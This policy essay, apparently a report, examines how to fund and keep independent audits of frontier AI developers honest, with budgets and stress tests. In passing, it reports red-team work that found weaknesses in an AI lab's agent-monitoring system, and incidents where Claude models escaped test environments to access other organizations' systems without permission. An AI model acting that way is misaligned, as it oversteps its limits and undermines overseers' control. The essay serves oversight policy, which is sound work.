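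Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012 after seven months. She said she was fired for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. She had secretly recorded meetings with her colleagues. The New York Fed denied her account, and a court dismissed her lawsuit before trial. Bank supervisors at least have legal authority to examine banks, while an AI company can currently ask an evaluator to leave if it dislikes the evaluator's work.

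### What companies have done since September

Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture on September 18. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that there are no standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

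A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, far more than any nonprofit evaluator spends. Faculty's independence depends on how much of Anthropic's share reaches it. Even $200 million would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, but it could be most of the evaluation team's income, as Enron's fees were for Andersen's Houston office. Accenture and Anthropic also agreed separately in December 2025 to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to help clients use Claude, so a damaging report could hurt Accenture's own sales.

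Anthropic's stated criteria for evaluators rule out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially. Outsiders could more easily judge whether Accenture meets these criteria if it published how much Anthropic pays it for evaluation and how much it earns from selling Claude-related services.

METR's arrangement poses less of a financial conflict of interest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people with employee-like access also received company equipment and workspace. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, responded that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, along with access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

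OpenAI has allowed some similar work. METR's *Updates* page describes how one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organization, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. They found several new weaknesses and published a report on October 22. A METR employee had spent three weeks doing the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. Evaluators have less time to make friends during short visits like these, but they can still find important problems.

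In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included evaluators inside companies among five principles for a US law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. A public listing would make it easier for former employees to sell their shares before they become evaluators. But an unfavorable report could then move the share price, so the company's lawyers may want to remove more from each report. Evaluators inside the company would also learn things that investors don't know, so METR and Accenture will need strict rules against trading on that information.

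METR's first reports from inside Anthropic don't suggest that it has been captured, since it questioned whether the company had missed its own warning threshold. But such early reports are weak evidence about cultural capture, which can take years to develop, as it seems to have done among the Australian audit partners. A better test would be to send in a new team after two years and compare its findings with the old team's.

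## Using law to create demand for AI audits

METR can work inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic agrees to it. A law requiring audits would make such arrangements harder to end and give auditors customers they could count on. But it would also bring in customers who never wanted an audit and need only the certificate.

Suppose a thorough audit costs $2 million, a superficial one costs $200,000, and both satisfy the law. A developer that volunteers for an audit to reassure a cautious hospital group has some reason to buy the thorough one, because the group may read the report. A developer that only has to prove compliance saves $1.8 million by buying the superficial one. If most developers do that, thorough auditors will have to lower their standards or close. A useful law therefore has to set a minimum standard for audits, and someone has to check that companies and auditors meet it.

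### New York City's law on hiring software

Since July 2023 New York City has enforced a law on software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use the software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates the ratio between the rates at which the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law doesn't require any particular result.

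In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators had checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits on only 18 and the required notice to applicants on 13. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the other 373 employers broke the law. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using their tools or decided that the law didn't apply to them.

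The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the law's enforcement. The responsible city department had received just two complaints about these tools in two years, which isn't surprising, since applicants often don't know that software has scored them. Three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline went to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

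Employers risked little by ignoring the law. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts as a separate violation. If the city catches an employer after 30 days, the fines could reach $44,000, more than twice the cost of a $20,000 audit. But if the chance of getting caught is 5%, the expected fine is only $2,200.

### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

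Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. This covers only about two dozen services, and the European Commission publishes their names, so no company can quietly decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

The article has three main rules on independence:

- The auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
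- The same auditor may not do these audits for more than ten years in a row.
- The fee may not depend on the result.

The audited company still chooses its auditor, and most of the early work went to big accounting firms. EY audited Google and Meta, whose financial accounts it also audits, while KPMG audited TikTok. X hired FTI Consulting, and the foundation behind Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, which specializes in checking AI systems. The ban on side services doesn't cover unrelated work, so a large firm can still earn much more from a platform than the audit fee.

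The companies published the first reports in late 2024. Most of the overall opinions were negative, even though the platforms met most of their individual obligations, because one failed obligation makes the whole opinion negative. A company that gets anything less than a fully positive opinion has a month to explain how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations. These audits were more than a formality, since auditors chosen and paid by the platforms documented failures in reports that the public could read.

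The audits were weakest on the hardest questions. The law requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, but doesn't define how much reduction is enough, so auditors often used the platform's own definitions and benchmarks. Some also gave no opinion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation that began before any of the audit reports existed.

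The EU also charges the platforms a levy for the Commission's own supervision, capped at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 an EU court annulled the decisions setting them because the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to set the calculation method. The court gave the Commission up to a year to fix this and let the fees stand in the meantime. A law creating an AI audit levy should include the formula for calculating it.

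Frontier AI looks more like the European case than the New York one. A regulator can name every large developer and notice within a day if one hasn't published its audit. But the question "has the developer sufficiently reduced the risk of losing control of its models?" is at least as vague as the questions that platform auditors struggled with.

### The EU's code of practice for AI models

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Signing is voluntary, but companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover for violating the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

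That chapter applies to models powerful enough to pose systemic risks, such as helping people build biological weapons or escaping human control. The developer must test the model for each of these risks and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. The developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, an earlier model that has met the code's conditions.

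A developer can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and couldn't appoint anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search.

This exception is understandable, since so few people can do the work that a shortage of evaluators could otherwise block every release. But it gives a developer a reason to search badly. A company could offer a low fee and one week of access, receive no serious applications, and report that it had tried. A public list of qualified evaluators, with the terms each developer offered them, would make this much easier to spot. A pooled fund would also help, since evaluators already on contract wouldn't need to apply.

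### From regulatory markets to licensed auditors

The American proposals go back to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a 2019 paper by Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI. They argued that governments couldn't keep up with AI and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Under their plan, a government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would license private regulators, and every company would have to buy the services of one of them. The private regulators would compete to find the cheapest and least intrusive ways to achieve the outcome, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies such a system would cover.

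The idea reached legislators as a proposal for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private auditors licensed by the government. Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted IVOs in several states. An early version in California, Senate Bill 813, stalled in 2025. It would have given developers certified by an IVO some protection from lawsuits, and therefore a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

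### What the Great American AI Act draft would require

The most detailed federal version is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft released on June 2, 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the licensing agency. The audit requirement would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A company that found a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power could escape the requirement.

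To get a licence, an auditor would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, report where its money comes from, and submit a plan of its methods. Developers would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Developers could impose narrow security rules, but the auditor would have to describe any significant limit in its report. The auditor's lead partner would personally sign a statement that the report leaves out nothing important. If new information made an earlier verdict invalid, the auditor would have seven days to tell the agency. A developer that failed to hire an auditor or refused it access could face a fine of up to $1 million a day.

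These are strong powers, and the access rules go well beyond what most evaluators get today. The timetable is much weaker.

| Time after the law passes | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| 60 days | The Commerce Secretary formally establishes the agency |
| About 5 months | The Secretary appoints its director |
| 12 months | Large developers hire licensed auditors |
| Every 6 months after that | Another audit |
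| 36 months | The agency's mandate and the audit requirement end unless Congress renews them |

The director would have about seven months to write the licensing rules, take public comments and approve the first auditors. Each developer would then undergo four audits, at 12, 18, 24 and 30 months, and perhaps a fifth as the law expired. An auditor that hired 20 specialists for this work could count on only about two years of legally required work. The expiry date would let Congress fix mistakes, but it would also discourage auditors from investing.

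The draft authorizes $100 million a year for the agency from 2027 to 2029, about ten times what the Center received in 2024. Congress would still have to provide the money in its annual budgets, and it would also have to cover standards, research and tests of foreign models. The agency could charge auditors and large developers fees to recover its costs and spend the fees without asking Congress again. According to Obernolte's office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, it could also pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. The draft caps their pay at the vice president's salary, which is still low for a leading AI researcher.

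The draft's most serious weakness is its standard for passing. Auditors would judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, meaning low enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the risk. A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model with a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected loss of $50 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were worth $60 billion but fail if they were worth $40 billion. The verdict could therefore depend on an economic forecast, probably based on the developer's own figures, that few safety evaluators are qualified to check. Hadfield and Clark's accident rate would be much easier to apply because a regulator can count accidents.

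The public would learn little from the audits. The reports would go to the agency and to any state attorneys general who asked for them, and they would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The agency would publish summaries that combine the findings of several audits, so a customer comparing two developers couldn't tell which one had the problems.

### Immunity for auditors

The draft would protect licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had audited. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they could prove willful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. By definition, an auditor that had followed the rules could not have committed willful misconduct. Someone who lost a home because an auditor was careless would get nothing from the auditor. The wording comes from a law that protects makers of emergency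 vaccines and drugs, and one clause still refers to a "covered countermeasure administered to" the victim.

Some limit on auditors' liability is reasonable. A nonprofit auditor with $10 million in reserves can't pay for a $1 trillion disaster, and no insurer would sell it a policy that large. Without a limit, the most careful organizations might refuse to do the work. Lawsuits also tend to be too slow to influence an auditor who is worried about losing a client next month, as the Brumadinho case suggests.

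But full immunity for carelessness goes too far. The law could instead cap an auditor's liability at, for example, five times its fee. An auditor paid $5 million could then lose at most $25 million. An insurer could cover part of that, and would have its own reason to examine how the auditor works before selling the policy. The developer should remain fully liable, as it would under this draft.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights nonprofit, warned in September that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people" (*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*). A developer that can't get legal immunity may still tell a jury that a government-licensed auditor approved its safeguards.

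### Should licensed auditors compete for clients?

Competition among auditors could improve auditing methods. Nobody knows yet how best to detect a model that hides its abilities, and five auditors will probably try more ideas than one government agency. A developer could also switch auditors if its current one was slow, leaked secrets or misunderstood the technology. If only one organization had a licence, it could become complacent, and its blind spots would affect the whole industry.

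Developers may choose the most lenient auditor, as drivers have often done with vehicle inspectors and bond issuers with rating agencies. The draft lets each developer hire its own auditor and doesn't explicitly forbid switching after a bad verdict. Since audits would happen every six months, a developer could try a new auditor within months.

The agency could revoke a lenient auditor's licence, but that threat deters leniency only if the agency catches it often enough. Suppose an auditor has two clients that each pay $10 million a year, and a reputation for leniency would attract a third, raising its income from $20 million to $30 million. If it would lose all of that income when caught, leniency still raises its expected income as long as the chance of getting caught is below one in three. The agency would struggle to reach that rate just by reading reports. The draft lets the agency order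 extra audits to reproduce earlier findings, which could serve as backchecks, but the developer, not the agency, would obtain them.

Revoking an auditor's licence is also hard when there are few auditors. If an auditor lost its licence while serving three of the six largest developers, those three would suddenly be unable to comply with the law. In 2005 US prosecutors decided not to indict KPMG over illegal tax shelters, partly because they feared losing another big accounting firm after the collapse of Arthur Andersen. Smaller penalties, such as fines or a ban on taking new clients, would be more credible threats.

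Auditors can compete without developers choosing between them. The agency could invite auditors to bid for three-year assignments, judge them on their methods and their record in backchecks, and choose among the best by lottery. Auditors would then win more work by developing good new methods rather than by being friendly to developers.

### State laws

The draft takes several ideas from California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026. That law makes large developers publish a safety framework and disclose how much outsiders took part in assessing their models, but it doesn't require an audit. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring annual third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

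The federal draft would override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, but states could still regulate how people use them. This is a reasonable trade if the federal audits work. If Congress passed the law and then gave the agency too little money to license anyone, the state rules could disappear with no working federal system to replace them.

If the draft doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to start again in the next one. A later version may look quite different. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2026) points out in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, a guide to state, federal and industry plans, that it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. Legislators can make companies buy audits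 before researchers solve these problems, but the early audits may deserve only modest confidence.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement that uses the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of checks:

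1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company responds.

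The controls should also stop models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

The accord creates no legal duties. It leaves open turning the measures into law later, but Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. A government task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the next steps. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the task force had adopted its charter. Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026),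 and American accountants had a similar system before Enron.

On December 3 the White House announced the first deadlines. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

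Oddly, companies have to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors might use. These are the companies' own internal standards, so an auditor could end up confirming that a company follows rules it wrote itself. A good auditor could use that month to object to weak standards if its contract allows it, but one that has already agreed to a narrow job probably can't.

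It is also unclear what the auditors are supposed to do. Under the September text, they would assess whether a company's controls work. Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Checking controls could mean reading policies and interviewing staff, while monitoring a model means testing it repeatedly. Companies could therefore claim to have met the deadline whether they hired an accounting firm for a few weeks or had METR work on site for a year.

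Anthropic has a head start because it already works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture. A company that started looking for an auditor on December 3 would have had four weeks, about as long as the public call that the EU code gives as an example. In that time it could probably sign a contract but not plan a serious audit. The announcements in early January will be more informative if they include the auditor's name, the scope of the work, who pays, and whether anyone outside the company will see the report.

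### What audit firms want

Some of the loudest calls for stricter rules come from companies that would sell the audits. Desai, whose firm Schellman offers accredited AI assurance, pointed out in November that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her example is a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, agrees to a narrow review of them, and then issues a favorable report, which customers may read as approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties before an assessment begins, and an independent review of the assessment's quality.

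Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another compliance firm, made a similar case three days later in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argues that a credible market would also protect auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't." This is the problem with the $200,000 audit, and Sullivan is well placed to notice it because he bids for these contracts.

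Both firms would gain from such rules. Established auditors already have accreditation, insurance and written procedures, so requiring these would cost them little and keep out smaller rivals. The requirement might also keep out the people best at testing frontier models. A nonprofit with 30 researchers may know how to find a hidden capability but have no experience with formal accreditation, while a large audit firm may have the opposite problem. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

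Evaluators have an interest in the rules too. In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asked companies to bring in several evaluation organizations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. This would give the Forum's members more work, but it would also make it harder for a developer to rely on one friendly auditor.

A licensing rule could require each audit team to include both kinds of specialist but let them come from different organizations. METR could then test the models while a firm such as Schellman checked the company's records, and neither would have to learn to do the other's work by the end of December.

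## Designing and budgeting an AI audit body: a worked example

The six developers now hiring auditors, and any legislator who wants to require audits, need to know what a serious audit costs. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and work at the two higher levels several million dollars a year. They attach "very high uncertainty" to these figures, so the figures are worth checking before anyone budgets with them.

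### Checking the price of an audit

Specialists' pay is the largest cost. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on salaries, according to its tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The highest-paid person listed received about $274,000, including benefits and pay from related organizations.

Pay has risen quickly since then. In a March 2026 job listing, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR offered $250,000 to $450,000. By August, it was offering $286,000 to $503,000 in another listing, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, so even the bottom of the range was above the highest pay in the 2024 filing. On its *Careers* page, METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" and retirement contributions of up to 8% of salary. METR's founder, Barnes, has written that fundraising limits recruitment to some degree because AI companies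 keep raising their offers.

The middle of the August range is about $395,000. If METR's total spending is still twice its salary costs, each specialist costs about $800,000 a year, including managers, benefits and computing. At that price, $300,000 to $600,000 pays three people for about 6 to 13 weeks, and $1 million pays five people for three months. Both durations fit those that Brundage and colleagues give for AAL-1 and AAL-2.

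The $800,000 figure is rough. METR's spending covers research as well as audits, so the figure is too high for an organization that only does audits. But METR also gets free tokens from developers, which an auditor might have to buy.

Large companies already pay much more than $1.5 million for financial audits. Microsoft paid Deloitte $53.9 million for its audit in the 2025 fiscal year. Alphabet paid EY $37.9 million in 2025 (Alphabet, *2026 Proxy Statement*, 2026), and Meta paid EY $21.4 million in 2024 (Meta, 2025). FERF, a research foundation for finance executives, found a median audit fee of $7.96 million among S&P 500 companies. These fees show that developers can afford a $1.5 million AI audit, but not that $1.5 million is enough to fund one.

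### The budget

Suppose six developers pay equal shares into a common fund. The fund chooses each developer's auditor by lottery for a three-year term and pays the auditor directly. All prices below are assumptions.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 6 developers × 2 audits × $1.5 million | $18.0 million |
| Full backchecks | 2 × $750,000 | $1.5 million |
| Fixed costs | See below | $5.0 million |
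| **Running costs** | | **$24.5 million** |
| Saving for a reserve | One year's running costs ÷ 5 years | $4.9 million |
| **Total for the first five years** | | **$29.4 million** |
| Each developer's share | $29.4 million ÷ 6 | $4.9 million |

Each $1.5 million audit pays for five specialists to work for about four and a half months, which should be enough for AAL-2. The auditor would examine the whole company twice a year instead of testing each new model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodically assessing a company is a much more promising way to find misalignment than assessing one model at its release.

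The same document describes the work behind METR's report on four companies in early 2026. METR used six benchmarks, gave AI agents eight open-ended challenges, and collected incidents that companies had reported publicly or privately. METR's evaluation software, Hawk, is free for others to use, so new auditors wouldn't all have to build their own.

The fixed costs include $2 million to keep the audit standard up to date and $1.6 million for two reviewers. The reviewers would spend about two months on each audit and repeat the tests that decided the verdict. They are needed because the two full backchecks by outside teams cover only one audit in six. The remaining $1.4 million pays for management, lawyers, insurance and secure computers.

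Specialists may be harder to find than money. The audits, backchecks and reviews need about 26 of them full-time, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. Most of those people already have other projects.

The fund would also need money before the developers' first payments arrive. Six months of fixed costs come to $2.5 million, which donors could plausibly provide. AVERI raised $7.5 million for its launch, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

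If the audits and backchecks cost twice as much as planned, running costs would be $44 million, or $7.3 million per developer, which is still less than the median financial audit fee in the S&P 500. Moving to AAL-3 at an assumed $5 million a year per developer would raise the planned running costs to $36.5 million. Brundage and colleagues think automation could make audits cheaper, but auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing power as the risks grow.

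### Three stress tests

The fund has $4.9 million in reserve after one year and $24.5 million after five, when each developer's payment falls to about $4.1 million. The table shows what happens at each point.

| Event | Costs that fall | After one year of saving | With a full reserve | Most useful contract term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer withdraws | $3 million, once its auditors' contracts end | The fund breaks even without using the reserve | More than 20 years | 12 months' notice, with payment in advance |
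| A grant covering a third of income ends | None | 12 months | 3 years | A fixed date for deciding on renewal, a year before the last payment |
| A developer refuses access but keeps paying | Almost none | The fund doesn't need the reserve | The fund doesn't need the reserve | A daily charge for delays, and an unfavorable finding if the refusal continues |

**One developer withdraws.** If a developer leaves during the first five years, the other five pay $24.5 million between them, which exactly covers the fund's running costs. The fund can keep the departed developer's auditors under contract for another year, but it has to stop adding to its reserve. If a developer leaves after the reserve is full, the fund eventually runs short by $1.1 million a year because its fixed costs stay the same. The other five could cover this by each paying about $220,000 more a year.

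The more serious loss is that nobody audits the developer that left. A year's notice lets the auditors finish and publish one more audit. If the developer has already paid for that year, it also has less reason to leave quickly after a bad draft report.

**A large grant ends.** In this test, a foundation provides a third of the income and the six developers provide the rest. When the grant ends, the auditors still have to examine six developers, so costs don't fall. Even if the fund stops adding to its reserve, it is short $4.9 million a year. If the grant ends after one year, the reserve covers that shortfall for 12 months, about as long as it usually takes to find another funder. The fund would have to cut audits if the grant ended in the first few months.

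Grants to real evaluators can be large and irregular. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists two from Coefficient Giving, $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. An evaluator that hires staff based on a grant like the second needs to know well before the money runs out whether another will follow.

METR was in a reasonable financial position at the end of 2024. Its net assets of $5.4 million could have kept it running at that year's level of spending for about eight months with no income, or for almost two years if it had lost a third of its income. Donors may have reserved some of this money for particular projects, so less may have been available in an emergency.

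**A developer refuses access.** Suppose an auditor reports that a developer's monitoring system is easy to disable, and the developer then stops answering its requests. The developer keeps paying, so the fund has no immediate money problem. But five specialists cost about $11,000 a day whether or not they have anything to examine. A 60-day delay would waste about $660,000, or 44% of the price of an audit.

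The contract should make the developer pay that daily cost on top of its normal contribution. But a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford $11,000 a day, so the auditor also needs a way to publish the refusal. Brundage and colleagues recommend following financial auditing here. If a developer refuses access without an adequate reason, the auditor should treat the missing evidence as unfavorable, so that the developer can't avoid a bad verdict by withholding evidence. An arbitrator should settle disputes.

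A fourth, much worse possibility is that all six developers leave together. A full reserve would then pay for one year of work, but the reserve after one year of saving would last less than two and a half months. A voluntary fund can't be protected against all its funders leaving at once.

### Each developer hires its own auditor

Developers are now trying this arrangement under the September accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

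The same 12 audits would cost $18 million. If each developer and its auditor spent $200,000 a year negotiating their contract, the total would be $19.2 million, or $5.3 million less than the pooled fund's running costs. But this total excludes backchecks, reviewers and funding for the standard. Developers could also save far more by ordering superficial audits.

The auditors do worse in the stress tests. Suppose three auditors have two developers each, and each auditor earns $6 million a year. An auditor that loses one client loses half its income, compared with a sixth for the fund. With a reserve of eight months' spending, or $4 million, it could keep its whole team for 16 months. A developer that dislikes a report can hire another auditor when the contract ends, without having to refuse access.

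A grant would give an auditor limited protection against depending on developers. Suppose a foundation and two developers each paid $2 million, a third of the auditor's budget. If the foundation withdrew, the auditor's reserve would cover the gap for two years. After that, the auditor would have to cut its work or ask the developers for more money, and each developer would then provide half the auditor's income.

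The auditor might also sell the developer other services. Alphabet paid EY $19.4 million in 2025 for "all other" services, about half as much as for the audit. Alphabet doesn't itemize these services, so they may include other kinds of audit. Deloitte has audited Microsoft since 1986, but Microsoft paid it only $10,000 in the same category, although it also bought $24.6 million of audit-related and tax services. A developer can therefore keep the same auditor for a long time and still buy little unrelated work from it.

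### A government institute does the audits

Governments usually pay specialists less than AI companies and nonprofits do. Suppose each specialist costs $500,000 a year instead of $800,000, but the institute needs a third more of them because experienced staff keep leaving. The 12 audits would then cost $15 million. With the same backchecks and fixed costs, running costs would be $21.5 million.

The UK AI Security Institute could probably afford these audits, and it has more than 100 technical staff. But the work would occupy about 30 full-time specialists, who would have to stop other work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would need more than twice the money it had available in 2024.

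If a developer withdrew, the institute wouldn't lose any money, but the withdrawal could prevent the audits unless a law required access. A budget cut would do more damage. If the institute lost a third of its budget and protected its backchecks and fixed costs, it would have to cancel about six of its 12 audits. It also couldn't count on a reserve to get through a bad year, because many government agencies have to return unspent money.

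| | Pooled fund | Developer's own auditor | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs | $24.5 million | $19.2 million | $21.5 million |
| Speed | Perhaps a year to agree on rules and assign auditors | Weeks to sign a contract | Quick for small tests; a year or more to hire enough staff |
| Expertise | Can combine several organizations | Depends on what each developer buys | Strong on classified risks, but often loses staff to companies |
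| Pressure from one developer | Low | High | Low on money, but high on access unless a law requires it |
| Exposure to politics | Low while voluntary, higher if a law sets the levy | Low | High |

The pooled fund costs each developer about $880,000 a year more than hiring its own auditor. The extra expense seems worthwhile because the fund pays for checks on the auditors' work and prevents a developer from replacing an auditor it dislikes. In Gujarat, a reform of pollution audits with these features reduced false passes by about 80%. Auditing pollution is much simpler than auditing AI, so the same improvement is far from certain.

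Developers could sign one-year contracts with their own auditors now and transfer the contracts to the fund once it exists. The fund could also pay a government institute to do its two full backchecks. The institute would need only about two full-time specialists for this, and it could use classified information that private auditors can't see. If a budget cut stopped the institute's work, the main audits would continue.

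### Warning signs

The fund should publish six measures every year, each with a threshold, so that outsiders can notice trouble early. If a measure crosses its threshold, the fund should explain why, and perhaps an extra backcheck should follow, although the crossing doesn't prove capture.

Financial auditors often limit the share of annual fees that can come from one client to 10% or 15%, according to Brundage and colleagues, who suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit. Even six equal payers into a fund would exceed both limits, since each would provide almost 17%. An auditor that works only for the fund gets all its income from one source, so outsiders should look at who pays into the fund.

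Pass rates are hard to compare because each auditor does so few audits. If every audit tests 50 claims, an auditor that does four audits a year has 200 results, and the others have 400 between them. If about 80% of claims normally pass, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 7 percentage points between that auditor's pass rate and the others' combined rate. But claims from the same developer tend to pass or fail together, and some developers really are safer, so 15 points is a more sensible threshold.

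The nearest benchmark for backchecks comes from financial auditing. Citing a survey by the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators, Ho reports that regulators found problems in 35% of the audits they inspected in 2025, up from a low of 26% in 2022. Since a problem found in an inspection doesn't always mean the audit reached the wrong verdict, an AI audit fund should aim for a lower rate of reversed results.

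| Measure | Warning threshold | Reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Largest payer's share of income | Above 25% | Six payers can differ somewhat in size, but losing any one of them won't cost more than a quarter of the income |
| Reserve | Below 6 months of running costs | Six months covers the loss of half the income for a year, for example if two large payers leave together |
| Pass rate by auditor | 15 points above the other auditors' average | About twice the gap that chance would normally produce |
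| Disagreement at backcheck | A recheck reverses a deciding result in 3 or more of the 12 audits | That is 25%, just below the lowest rate of problems in financial audits |
| Time waiting for access | More than 14 days per audit | Two weeks of idle specialists cost about $150,000, or 10% of the audit |
| Findings published | Below 80%, or any deciding finding missing | A judgement: it leaves room for real security secrets but not for hiding the verdict; a finding counts as published even if its evidence stays secret |
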